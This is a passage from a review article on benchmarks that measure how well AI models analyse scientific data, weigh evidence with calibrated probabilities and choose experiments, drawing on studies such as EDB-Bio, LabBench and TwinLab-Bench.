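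They write that a physicist who reads one of the reports quickly usually can't tell it from the work of a junior graduate student. Resembling a student's work is a weaker standard than correctness, as the plausible failures in microscopy show. The researchers checked two of the results more closely and present the rest mainly as demonstrations, not as scientific findings. They ran each analysis only once. Collider-Bench is a more controlled test that requires agents to reproduce published searches for new particles in simulation. Moreno and colleagues report that no agent reliably beat a baseline of a physicist working with the AI.

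*Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes a similar trial with simulated data for a proposed Chinese collider. The agent first rebuilt a published analysis, so the researchers could compare results, then investigated a question with no known answer. The researchers warn that success with one quantity doesn't show that an agent would be reliable on other collider tasks.

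### From sequencing machines to conclusions

Much raw data in biology comes in files too long for anyone to read, such as the output of DNA sequencing machines. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) gives an idea of how much harder tasks are for models when they include such material. The benchmark has 750 tasks by 173 scientists with industry experience, each graded on an expert rubric of about 25 criteria. An answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, passed 36.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%.

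GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the tasks that contained only text, but 28.1% of those with attached files or web links. GPT-5.5 passed 29.9% and 21.9%, respectively. OpenAI found that the models had trouble extracting information from complex figures and long sequence files and using it in their answers. The two sets contain different tasks, so some of the drop may come from harder science. OpenAI had 453 other experts judge whether the tasks were realistic and useful, but its announcement includes no scores for scientists answering them.

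Models can also read a file correctly and then analyze it incorrectly. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests decisions in computational biology, such as whether a pattern is real or noise and whether the data can answer the question. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the 129 problems, and its more expensive Pro version solved 31.5%. The best model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 16.0%.

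*GeneBench-Pro*, the accompanying paper, reports that models often noticed a warning sign in the data but did not adjust their analysis for it. The chemist with the lead samples would make the same mistake by noting that the furnace behaved differently on Tuesday and then comparing Monday's readings with Tuesday's anyway. A test that checked only whether the model had spotted the problem would miss this failure to choose the right analysis.

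The longest of these tests is BixBench3 (Koch, 2026), in which an agent has to repeat the computational work of an entire published study. It has 20 tasks, with an average of 67 gigabytes of raw data each. In a typical task, a sequencing machine has produced millions of short strings of letters from the active genes in some cells. The agent matches the strings to genes and counts them, tests which genes are more active in one group of cells than another, and looks for biological processes that those genes have in common. Across the 20 tasks, a program checks 138 such results against the published versions.

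Koch's instructions specify the general methods, because an agent that chose a different but valid method would get different numbers and lose points. The test therefore measures only whether agents can carry out a plan they are given. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. GPT-5.6 Sol came first among the original 13 models, with 48% of the points. Edison Scientific's current leaderboard, *BixBench3* (2026), lists Gemini 4 Argon at 52.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 51.5%.

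In the original tests, results that came directly from the raw data scored 0.30 on average, and those that needed at least three stages scored 0.24. The drop would be larger if errors at each stage were independent, since an agent with a 30% chance of getting each of three stages right would get all three right less than 3% of the time. Many of the failures must therefore have spoiled a run from the start or affected all of it. Stopping early and repeating the same failed step were both about twice as common in the lowest-scoring quarter of runs as in all runs.

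No scientists repeated these analyses for comparison either. Anthropic's BioMysteryBench is a partial exception. It removes labels, such as where a sample came from, from real biological data, and the agent has to recover them by analysis. According to Vals AI, a company that tests models, up to five experts attempted each problem, and a problem counts as solvable by humans if at least one succeeded. This separates problems that people can solve from those that may be beyond them, but it doesn't show how a typical expert would score.

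### Which failure is shrinking fastest

None of these studies has measured misperception, wrong analysis and neglect of context separately in successive generations of models. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, which tested 15 models of different strengths on several thousand questions about tables of scientific data. They traced each wrong answer to the stage where the model made its first mistake. Stronger models more often understood what the question covered and found the relevant variables, but they still had trouble choosing a procedure, working out how the variables were related and drawing a valid conclusion. Mistakes at these later stages made up most of their errors. GPT-5.4, for example, correctly answered 95% of open-ended questions that required describing the data, but only 53% of those about cause and effect.

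The tables contained no images, so the study can't show whether models are getting better at seeing. But it does suggest that they learn to find the relevant information sooner than they learn what to do with it. Scores for successive OpenAI models on three of the tests are roughly consistent with this:

| Test | Main demand | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBasicsBench | Interpreting everyday laboratory images and readings | – | 43.8% | 66.7% |
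| GeneBench-Pro | Choosing an analysis | 12.0% | 28.7% | – |
| BixBench3 | Carrying out a long analysis to a set plan | 43.1% | 48.0% | 49.2% |

Misperception of ordinary two-dimensional images is probably declining fastest. The largest gain in the table is on BioBasicsBench, and agents already do well on the routine images in BIABench. This evidence is indirect because a BioBasicsBench score also depends on analysis and context. OpenAI also built both the test and the models. Three-dimensional and time-lapse images remain difficult.

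Models are also choosing better analyses. GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than twice as many GeneBench-Pro problems as GPT-5.5, though it still failed on most of them. Training on automatically marked questions may help further. Shi and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on synthetic examples, and its accuracy on new open-ended questions of the same kind rose from 5% to 53%, close to GPT-5.4's 58%. This supports the view that models can learn judgement from records and results, although a model trained on synthetic tables may do less well on real laboratory data.

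There is least evidence of progress in models' use of experimental context. LabOPBench found many recommendations that didn't fit the experiment, but it didn't compare successive versions of the same model. According to Sina, OpenAI still lists the use of context among its models' weaknesses, along with reading images and checking controls. Some context is also missing from the files a model receives because nobody recorded it.

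## Do models give evidence the right weight?

Suppose a biologist suspects that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in lung cancer cells, then learns that it did so in breast cancer cells. The finding makes the hypothesis more likely, but lung cancer cells may respond differently. The biologist may read the result correctly and still overestimate or underestimate how strongly it supports the hypothesis.

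Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) of Edison Scientific measured how well language models weigh evidence in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They built EDB-Bio, a benchmark with 96,000 biological hypotheses for training models and 6,000 more for testing them. For each hypothesis, the model receives up to 16 results from related experiments and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers then compare this estimate with the result of a direct test, which they withheld from the model.

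### Hypotheses about drugs, genes and traits

The hypotheses come from three public datasets. The first records how 179 drugs change gene activity in 49 kinds of lab-grown cancer cells. The second shows which genes cancer cells need to grow, which biologists discover by disabling genes and observing the effect on growth. The third is a catalogue of published links between genetic variants and human traits.

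A hypothesis about a drug counts as true if the gene's activity changed in the predicted direction by a factor of more than about 1.4 and the change was statistically significant. The evidence might include the same drug's effect on the gene in other cells, or the effect of a similar drug. Igoe and colleagues also added irrelevant results, which make up a little over a third of the evidence for the drug hypotheses. Most of the results are inconclusive, so the model has to find the few that matter.

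Even an ideal forecaster could not get a perfect score, because the answer key depends on a single noisy result and a fixed cut-off. A gene whose activity rose by a factor of 1.39 counts against the hypothesis, while one whose activity rose by a factor of 1.43 counts for it.

### Scoring a probability

The main measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome θ, which is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false:

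$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\theta_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A model that gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the hypothesis is true and 0.81 if it is false. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 adds 0.25 each time, and so scores 0.25. Half of the hypotheses in EDB-Bio are true, so no other constant answer scores better, and a forecaster who scores above 0.25 would have done better to ignore the evidence and answer 0.5 every time.

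A model can get a bad Brier score because it can't tell true hypotheses from false ones, or because it can tell them apart but states the wrong probabilities. Igoe and colleagues separate these problems with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen true hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

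AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it doesn't measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things turn out true. A model that gave every true hypothesis a probability of 0.2 and every false one 0.1 would have a perfect AUROC but poor calibration, with a Brier score of 0.325 if half the hypotheses were true.

### Good rankings and bad probabilities

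The leading models in the test, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had a milder form of this problem. Their AUROC scores were 0.752 and 0.737, so each ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three times in four. But their Brier scores were 0.277 and 0.288, both worse than the 0.25 they would have got by assigning every hypothesis a probability of 0.5.

The models' probabilities were mostly too low, and one likely reason is that the researchers had made true hypotheses unusually common. In the drug collection, only about 9% of all measurements show a significant change. Because most drugs have little effect on most genes, it is reasonable for a model to start with a low probability. Always answering 0.1 would give a good Brier score of about 0.08 if 9% of the hypotheses were true, but a poor score of 0.41 when half of them are.

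The scores for each collection fit this explanation. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.338 on the drug hypotheses and 0.292 on the genes that cancer cells need, which are also rare. It scored 0.202 on the catalogue of genetic links, which consists mostly of positive findings, and this was clearly better than the constant guess. GPT-5.6 Sol also did best on the catalogue, but its score of 0.257 was no better than guessing.

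But a mistaken starting point doesn't explain everything. When Igoe and colleagues told the models to begin from a probability of 0.5, their calibration improved modestly but their rankings got worse. Adjusting the stated probabilities afterwards with a simple formula improved calibration more, bringing it close to that of a specially trained model. But fitting the formula requires hypotheses whose answers are already known, and the formula can't improve the rankings.

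### Training a model to state honest probabilities

If developers rewarded a model only for being on the right side of 0.5, a forecast of 0.51 would get the same reward as one of 0.99, and training would not teach the model to distinguish a good guess from near certainty. A strictly proper scoring rule solves this problem because a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its actual probability estimate.

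The Brier score is such a rule. If a hypothesis is true with probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the penalty is smallest when p equals q. For a hypothesis with a 70% chance of being true, the average penalty is 0.21 for answering 0.7, 0.25 for hedging at 0.5, and 0.30 for claiming certainty that it's true.

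Igoe and colleagues used rules of this kind to train three versions of Qwen3, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, and called the results Ibis0. Two versions state a probability in text, one immediately and the other after written reasoning. They were trained by reinforcement learning with the reward 1 − (p − θ)². The third, the classifier, outputs a single number. It was trained to minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. Cross-entropy is also strictly proper, but it penalises confident mistakes more severely than the Brier score does.

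| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Qwen3, untrained, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.704 | 0.270 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 | 0.260 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 | 0.239 |
| Ibis0 with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.733 | 0.033 |
| Ibis0 without reasoning | 0.193 | 0.773 | 0.032 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 0.820 | 0.066 |

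The version with reasoning ranked hypotheses slightly less well than Claude Opus 5, so its better Brier score came from better calibration, not from being better at telling true hypotheses from false ones. The classifier improved on Claude Opus 5 in both ranking and calibration. Its Brier score of 0.177 is about what a well-calibrated forecaster would get by giving every hypothesis a probability of either 0.77 or 0.23, so its predictions were informative but often wrong.

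These results support the optimists' prediction that models become well calibrated once developers score their forecasts. The case was favourable, though, because the researchers had tens of thousands of similar hypotheses with known answers, and few questions in science have so many.

### How far one result should move a belief

A good average score can hide bad reactions to individual results. To measure these reactions, Igoe and colleagues used the weight of evidence, a quantity that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1950. It is the change in the logarithm of the odds, where a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p). In decibans, a unit from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, the weight of a result that moves a belief from p₀ to p₁ is

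$$w=10\log_{10}\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

Suppose a model raises its probability for a claim from 0.50 to 0.80 after seeing one result. The odds rise from 1 to 4, an update of about 6 decibans. If the result justified only half that update, about 3 decibans, the odds should have risen to 2, which is a probability of about 0.67.

Because decibans are logarithmic, those from independent pieces of evidence can be added. A further 6 decibans would take the model from 0.80 to about 0.94. In the protein assay discussed earlier, a missing signal was worth about 13 decibans against the hypothesis to someone who fully trusted the assay, but less than 3 to someone who thought it worked only 40% of the time.

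For 768 of the test hypotheses, Igoe and colleagues revealed the results one at a time and asked each model for a new probability after every result. They grouped the updates by size and checked how often the hypotheses were true, comparing only updates that started from similar probabilities. If a model's updates are well calibrated, the odds that a hypothesis is true should be four times as high after an update of 6 decibans as after an update close to zero.

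A slope summarises whether each model's updates were the right size. A slope of 1 means that the updates are the right size on average, and a slope of 0.5 means that the evidence justifies only half of each update. Every model had a slope below 1, so all of them overreacted. Untrained Qwen3 without reasoning had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. For example, when it moved from 0.50 to 0.80, it should have moved only to about 0.54. The leading models overreacted less.

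Ibis0 without reasoning came closest to making updates of the right size, with a slope of 0.89. The classifier had the best Brier score but a slope of only 0.41. Some of its excessive updates presumably cancelled out as results accumulated. It also gave somewhat more weight to results it saw early. When the researchers paired a supporting result with a matching refuting one, the weight it gave the pair differed from the sum of the separate weights by about 4 decibans.

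Random variation may account for some of the apparent overreaction. A language model can give slightly different probabilities for the same evidence, and the researchers asked it only once at each step. This variation makes the updates look larger than the model's real change of belief. The classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, so random variation can't explain its slope of 0.41.

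A model can also react strongly to single results but learn little overall. After all 16 results, Claude Opus 5 had moved towards the truth by an average of 1.4 decibans, equivalent to going from a probability of 0.50 to 0.58. The classifier had moved by 3.7 decibans, equivalent to going from 0.50 to 0.70.

### What the experts ranked

No scientists made forecasts for EDB-Bio, so it can't show whether the models weigh evidence better or worse than people do. But bioinformaticians with doctoral-level training and published work in the relevant fields did rank the types of evidence by how much they should matter. For a drug hypothesis, they ranked results for the same drug in other cells first, followed by drugs that work by the same mechanism, other drugs in the same cells, a summary of the drug's effects on all genes, and finally irrelevant results.

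The models' largest updates only loosely followed these rankings. Igoe and colleagues measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Ibis0 without reasoning had the highest correlations among the trained models, 0.18 to 0.37 across the three collections, compared with 0.09 to 0.19 for the classifier. Correlations near 1 would be unrealistic, because even a highly relevant experiment should barely change a belief if its result is inconclusive.

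Some of the disagreements were systematic. On drug hypotheses, every model gave too little weight to drugs with the same mechanism. Claude Opus 5 also gave more weight to the summary of all genes than to measurements of the gene in question. On genetic links, every model relied heavily on what the same variant does to other traits. The experts thought that links between the same trait and other variants in the gene were better evidence. Igoe and colleagues say the experts' rankings could be partly at fault. Without forecasts from the experts, nobody can tell whether following their rankings would have produced better predictions.

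### Calibration transfers, but discrimination doesn't

To find out whether the classifier had learned a general skill, Igoe and colleagues trained new versions on two of the collections and tested them on the third. They compared each version with untrained Qwen3 and with the classifier trained on all three.

| Collection left out of training | Untrained Qwen3, without reasoning | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three |
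|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| Genetic links | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 |

*Brier scores on the collection left out of training.*

The versions trained on two collections kept between 26% and 70% of the improvement in Brier score, almost all of it from better calibration. They separated true hypotheses from false ones in the unfamiliar collection about as well as untrained Qwen3 did. This counts against the idea that training on EDB-Bio teaches scientific judgement in general, though it isn't surprising, since a biologist who moved from drugs to genetics would also need to learn which evidence to trust in the new field.

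Even the transfer of calibration may be partly due to the benchmark's design. Half of the hypotheses in every collection are true, so a model that learned to keep its probabilities centred on 0.5 would seem well calibrated in all three. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge this. If EDB-Bio gave a calibrated probability of 0.70, the same evidence would justify only about 0.19 in a laboratory where 9% of hypotheses were true. Users would have to make this correction themselves, but they seldom know what share of their hypotheses is true.

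The classifier's score on genetic links also partly reflects what it had learned before it was given any evidence. Without any results, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.73, and the 16 results added only 0.05. Variants that lie close together on a chromosome are often inherited together and carry nearly the same signal, and the researchers did not filter out such near-duplicates. The measurements behind 53% of the test hypotheses about genetic links also appeared as evidence in the training data. But removing the overlapping hypotheses from all three collections changed the Ibis0 models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so direct memorisation explains little of the result.

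Igoe and colleagues also acknowledge that they trained only one family of models at one size, reduced every hypothesis to true or false, and treated a belief as a single probability. The models saw tidy summaries of experiments instead of papers or raw data. They could weigh a reported p-value, but they had little chance to notice a careless method or a missing control, which experienced scientists often consider when deciding how far to trust a result.

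### Using beliefs to pick an experiment

A forecaster with good probabilities can use them to decide what to measure next. Igoe and colleagues hid the results of 16 experiments and had different methods choose which one to reveal. They scored each choice by how much it reduced uncertainty about the hypothesis, measured in bits:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Uncertainty is greatest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1 bit. At 0.8 it is 0.72 bits, so a result that moves a belief from 0.5 to 0.8 provides 0.28 bits of information.

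The simplest method prompted a model to name the most informative experiment. The alternative calculated how much each experiment could be expected to reduce the classifier's uncertainty. For each candidate, the classifier estimated the chance that the result would support the experiment's own hypothesis, and another trained model wrote one plausible result that supported it and one that did not. The classifier then updated its belief on each invented result, and the program averaged the remaining uncertainty. If experiment A would move the belief from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, and B would move it only to 0.55 or 0.45, the program chooses A.

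The first experiment chosen by calculation provided 0.155 bits of information on average, compared with at most 0.062 for any prompted model and 0.023 for random choice. When prompted directly, Ibis0 did no better than the leading models, so calibration helped only when the program used the probabilities in an explicit calculation.

The comparison favours the calculation because the researchers used the Ibis0 classifier to measure the gain from every method. The calculation selected experiments to reduce that classifier's uncertainty, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could only estimate which experiments would do so. When Igoe and colleagues instead tracked how quickly belief in the correct answer grew, the calculation did only slightly better than prompting Claude Opus 5. The calculation needed 30% to 40% fewer experiments than random choice to reach a given level of belief. On the drug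 hypotheses, it had no clear advantage over the leading models even when the gain was measured in bits.

The calculation also treats every experiment as equally expensive and requires a list of candidate experiments. Scientists usually have to think of the candidates themselves. When *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) asked agents to choose next steps from real laboratory records, the best agent met only 40.8% of the criteria.

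### Predicting a result from the method alone

Scientists often have to predict an outcome without seeing 16 related results. Sehwag and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in SciPredict. The best models scored slightly higher than scientists but, unlike the scientists, couldn't tell which outcomes they could predict.

SciPredict took $336,000 and 7,380 hours of experts' time to build. Experts based each question on a recent paper, describing the experiment and its measurements but leaving out the outcome. They covered 33 subfields and excluded simulations and purely theoretical work. A separate group of scientists then answered the questions, explained their reasoning and rated how feasible it was to predict the outcome without doing the experiment.

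The scientists were correct about 80% of the time when they rated an outcome as very predictable, but only about 20% of the time overall, so they can have given that rating to at most about a quarter of the questions. Most of the time they correctly recognised that they didn't know. A laboratory could use such ratings to decide which experiments it might safely skip, but it couldn't use the models' ratings this way. On EDB-Bio, by contrast, the models' probabilities were badly scaled but contained useful information about which hypotheses were true.

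Missing facts explain only a small part of the models' difficulty. Sehwag and colleagues gave the models background knowledge selected by experts, mainly from earlier studies cited in the papers, and this raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average. When the models wrote their own background notes, their accuracy often fell. Adding these notes to the experts' selection also made the results worse in most cases. The notes often contained irrelevant details or misleading assumptions.

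The models usually interpreted the questions correctly. They failed mainly because they got facts wrong or reasoned badly. They also did worse when they had to give a number than when they could choose from a list, as one would expect if they could often predict roughly what would happen but not the size of the effect.

### Twenty-one unpublished results

EDB-Bio uses public data, which a leading model may have seen during training. OpenAI avoided this problem in Bio-Probe, an exploratory test in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), by collecting 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. For each result, the model reads the experimental context and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supported the hypothesis. The test aims to explore whether a model could help researchers decide which hypotheses to test, according to the description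 quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). That description doesn't mention any forecasts by scientists to compare with the model's.

A test with only 21 results can reveal very large differences between forecasters but not moderate ones. A well-calibrated model that always gives probabilities of 0.7 or 0.3 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, better than the 0.25 for always guessing 0.5. With 21 independent results, however, its actual score would typically vary by about 0.04 in either direction, so it could easily look no better than the constant guess. On the 6,000 hypotheses of EDB-Bio, the margin of error for Claude Opus 5's score was less than 0.01.

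Calibration is even harder to judge from so few cases. If a well-calibrated model gives each of five hypotheses a probability of 0.8, about four should turn out to be true. But if the real chance for each were only 0.5, three or more would still turn out to be true half the time. The 21 results may also provide less information than 21 independent results would, because each academic supplied three on average, and experiments from the same laboratory may share methods and mistakes.

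## Can models choose the experiment that would settle a question?

A drug that slows down an enzyme may compete with the substrate, the molecule the enzyme acts on, for the same place on the enzyme, or it may attach somewhere else. Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, use this case to show that two explanations can fit the first measurements equally well but predict different results when someone adds a large amount of substrate. The extra substrate crowds out a competing drug but does not affect one attached elsewhere.

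In the simplest versions of the two explanations, the reaction rate v depends on the substrate concentration S like this:

$$v_{\text{competing}}=\frac{VS}{K(1+d)+S}\qquad\qquad v_{\text{elsewhere}}=\frac{VS}{(1+d)(K+S)}$$

V is the maximum rate, K is the concentration at which the enzyme without the drug reaches half that rate, and d is the strength of the dose. With V = 100, K = 10 and d = 1, the predicted rates at S = 1 are 4.8 and 4.5, too close for an assay with a 10% error to distinguish. At S = 1,000 they are 98 and 50. Measuring at the higher concentration is therefore a discriminating test, an experiment whose possible outcomes favour different explanations.

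The biochemist can interpret the first measurements by comparing both explanations with numbers that already exist. Choosing the second measurements is harder, because the biochemist has to work out what each explanation predicts under conditions nobody has tried, and find conditions where the predictions differ by more than the noise. The test must also be affordable. A program like Igoe and colleagues' can rank candidate tests, but somebody has to propose them first.

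Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried to score these skills separately. They gave ten models simulated chemical reactions and asked which of 20 mechanisms had produced the data. Each model could choose the starting concentrations for five experiments, and two language models graded its written reasoning. The weaker models often kept a correct list of plausible mechanisms and could explain how these differed, but were less reliable at turning the differences into a suitable experiment and a specific prediction. Two researchers with chemistry expertise, who did not attempt the task themselves, also graded 60 of the reasoning records. Their grades supported the automatic ones for prediction, but less consistently for experiment design, so the evidence of a separate weakness in design is tentative.

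### Twenty decisions from laboratory records

LabBench, which Gamow Labs released in September 2026, uses real records from drug discovery and genomics. Each of its 20 tasks gives the agent the records that existed when a laboratory had to decide what to do next, and the agent has to commit to a next step. Reilly and colleagues then grade its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

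Five agents attempted each task once. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, though GPT-6 Astra typically took 5 minutes and Claude Opus 5.5 took 35. Grok 4.7 met 29.6%, Muse Spark 1.3 met 28.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash met 18.4%. Because there were so few tasks, the uncertainty range for GPT-6 Astra's score is wide, from 34% to 48%.

The agents met 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was, but only 21% of those for choosing, committing to or ranking something. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first, and the best agent met only 9% of the criteria on experiment design. The agents didn't always choose badly, however, since GPT-6 Astra met 52% of the criteria about a task's core decision.

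The agents also tended to miss the same criteria. If their failures had been unrelated, about 15% of the criteria would have been missed by all five, but the actual figure was 45%. Either some of these decisions are hard for every current model, or some of the criteria require things that a good scientist might not have said either.

One task concerns preparing DNA for sequencing. The laboratory used Tn5, an enzyme that cuts DNA into fragments and attaches the tags that a sequencing machine needs. The laboratory varied the amount of enzyme and the reaction time, then measured the fragments' lengths in base pairs, the units of DNA.

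| Condition | Most common length | Rest of the trace | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 µL of enzyme for 2 minutes | 210 base pairs | Falls away smoothly | The laboratory |
| 2.5 µL of enzyme for 5 minutes | 238 base pairs | Broad shoulder of fragments, some over 1,000 base pairs | All five agents |

All five agents preferred the larger peak, at 238 base pairs, and ignored the shoulder beside it, which was DNA that the enzyme had failed to cut. Reading the position of each peak is easy, but an agent also has to realise that a large amount of uncut DNA matters more than a difference of 28 base pairs between the peaks.

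The rubric treats the laboratory's actual decision as correct, which is reasonable in the Tn5 task because the reason for the decision is visible in the trace. In other cases, a laboratory may choose an experiment because it already has the reagents or because a collaborator wants the result. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Benchling, a laboratory software company, lists separating "idiosyncratic decisions from sound scientific reasoning" among the problems that test builders have to solve. Biologists checked every LabBench task, but Reilly and colleagues give no score for biologists attempting the tasks. Without one, LabBench can't confirm their claim that only human experts choose experiments reliably today.

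Gamow also made the tasks harder when a model solved them too easily, so the scores probably understate how well agents would do on typical laboratory decisions. The company sells this kind of data and offers in its announcement to produce more, so it benefits if AI developers conclude that their models need training in experimental design.

### One sentence that changed five answers

Very hard benchmarks sometimes contain criteria that nobody could reasonably meet. To check for this, Reilly and colleagues took five core decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task. Each sentence pointed to evidence GPT-6 Astra already had, without stating the answer. The model then got all five decisions right.

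| Task | Score without the hint | Score with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next two experiments on a drug's effects | 20% | 75% |
| Reviewing a model of chromosome structure | 23% | 64% |
| Picking RNA transcripts that may code for proteins | 50% | 82% |
| Weighing evidence on DNA motifs across datasets | 35% | 60% |
| Preparing DNA with Tn5 | 35% | 40% |

The first task involved four treatments that kill cells. Fifteen minutes after treatment, one of them had produced by far the strongest signal from NF-κB, a group of proteins that switches on genes when a cell is under stress. The signal might have been helping to kill the cells or might have been a side effect, and no experiment in the records could show which. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out but ranked it second. With the hint "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander," GPT-6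 Astra met 15 of the 20 criteria instead of 4.

Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably recall it. The hints contained no biology, and in the NF-κB task most of the agents had already thought of the right experiment. GPT-6 Astra attempted each hinted task only once, but luck is unlikely to explain its success. If it had a 50% chance of getting each decision right on a second attempt without help, it would have got all five right only about 3% of the time.

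But the person who wrote each hint knew the answer, and so had already decided which detail in the records mattered. Jain had no such hint about LK-99. In the NF-κB task, the hint is close to a definition of a discriminating test. In the Tn5 task, the hint was to judge each trace by "its whole size distribution", which is in effect a warning not to rely on the peak.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that GPT-6 Astra knew the relevant biology, but none that it could have found the decisive consideration by itself. A useful next step would be to add the same general advice, such as the sentence about causes and bystanders, to every task. If scores rose on tasks that the advice was not written for, the models would need only a reminder, which developers could easily supply. If only tailored hints worked, the people who wrote them would be supplying most of the judgement. A hint's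 effect can also be narrow. In the Tn5 task, the hint led GPT-6 Astra to switch to the laboratory's condition, but its score rose by only five percentage points because it still failed most of the other criteria.

### When agents see the results of their choices

LabBench ends after the model makes a decision. But three benchmarks from October and November 2026 return results, so an agent can learn from one experiment before choosing the next. They are *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026), *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) and *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026).

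| Benchmark | What the agent chooses | Where the results come from |
|---|---|---|
| LabBench | The next step, once | Real records, with no new results |
| TwinLab-Bench | Any experiment it can describe, within a budget | Mostly real records and programs fitted to the same laboratory's data |
| Autonomous Science Bench | Which items in a catalogue to measure | Published measurements in five cases, a statistical model in the sixth |
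| SlowLab | Growing conditions and planting dates for a greenhouse | Simulation, using real weather records |

TwinLab-Bench comes closest to testing whether an agent can settle a question. In most of its 52 tasks, the agent receives the notebooks, data and provisional conclusions that a real laboratory had at some point, and must decide which conclusions are right. The agent describes the experiments it wants in ordinary language, and a second agent returns the results. The second agent looks up the recorded reading if the laboratory did the experiment, and otherwise usually runs a program that estimates the reading from the laboratory's other data. To test these programs, Wan and Zhu withheld some of the recorded readings in three tasks and rebuilt the programs without them. The typical error was under 3%, even for conditions outside the range of the remaining data.

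Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 45.0 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 40.2. GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first on LabBench, scored 30.7. A run gets zero unless it earns full credit on every finding that Wan and Zhu consider essential, so these scores aren't comparable with LabBench percentages.

Wan and Zhu examined 16 runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on tasks that needed experiments. The most common error, in seven runs, was accepting an explanation without testing it against the alternative. In four others the model relied on weak early evidence, in one it used up a scarce material too soon, and in the remaining four it made mistakes in reading or reporting the results.

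In one of these tasks, an assay for glycogen, a stored form of sugar, gave readings about 30% too low in oyster tissue. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water, ruled them out and attributed the error to the calibration. It never tested the step that transferred one microlitre of sample, which was delivering only about 70% of the intended amount. It measured the samples again, but this couldn't distinguish a bad calibration from a short transfer because both give low readings. Measuring a known amount of glycogen with and without the one-microlitre step would have distinguished them.

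Allowing more experiments rarely turned a failed run into a success. Wan and Zhu doubled the budget for the eight failed runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 had used at least 90% of it, and only two then succeeded. Three of the six that failed again left over 30% of the larger budget unused.

Claude Opus 5.5 also sometimes lost points after making the right choice. It wrote a plan before each run, and Wan and Zhu compared the plan with the decisions that mattered in the task. In 11 of the cases where it lost points, it had planned the right decision in full. In nine of these, it followed the plan but then drew the wrong conclusion from the results or misreported them. Interpretation is therefore also a weakness, which a reader might overlook because of LabBench's 47% and 21%.

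When Wan and Zhu replayed the steps that an expert would take according to the records, the average score was 97.8. This shows that the tasks can be solved, but it doesn't measure how well scientists would do, because the steps come from records in which the answer is already known.

### Searching a catalogue and running a greenhouse

Autonomous Science Bench tests a narrower skill. In one of its six campaigns, the agent looks for improved versions of an enzyme that breaks down DNA. It can order measurements of 384 variants, in four batches, from a catalogue of 20,000. To pass, it must find at least 190 good variants from at least 175 families and deliver a program that predicts which of 5,000 other variants are good. Choosing at random would find about 76 good variants. In one attempt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 195 but failed because many were near-copies of each other, so they covered only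 142 families.

GPT-6 Astra passed 72% of its 18 attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67%. The ten models together passed 51 of 180 attempts (28%). Of the 129 failures, 29 missed only the target for finding good designs, 34 missed only the target for prediction, and 66 missed both. An agent can evidently find good designs without learning what makes them good, or the other way round.

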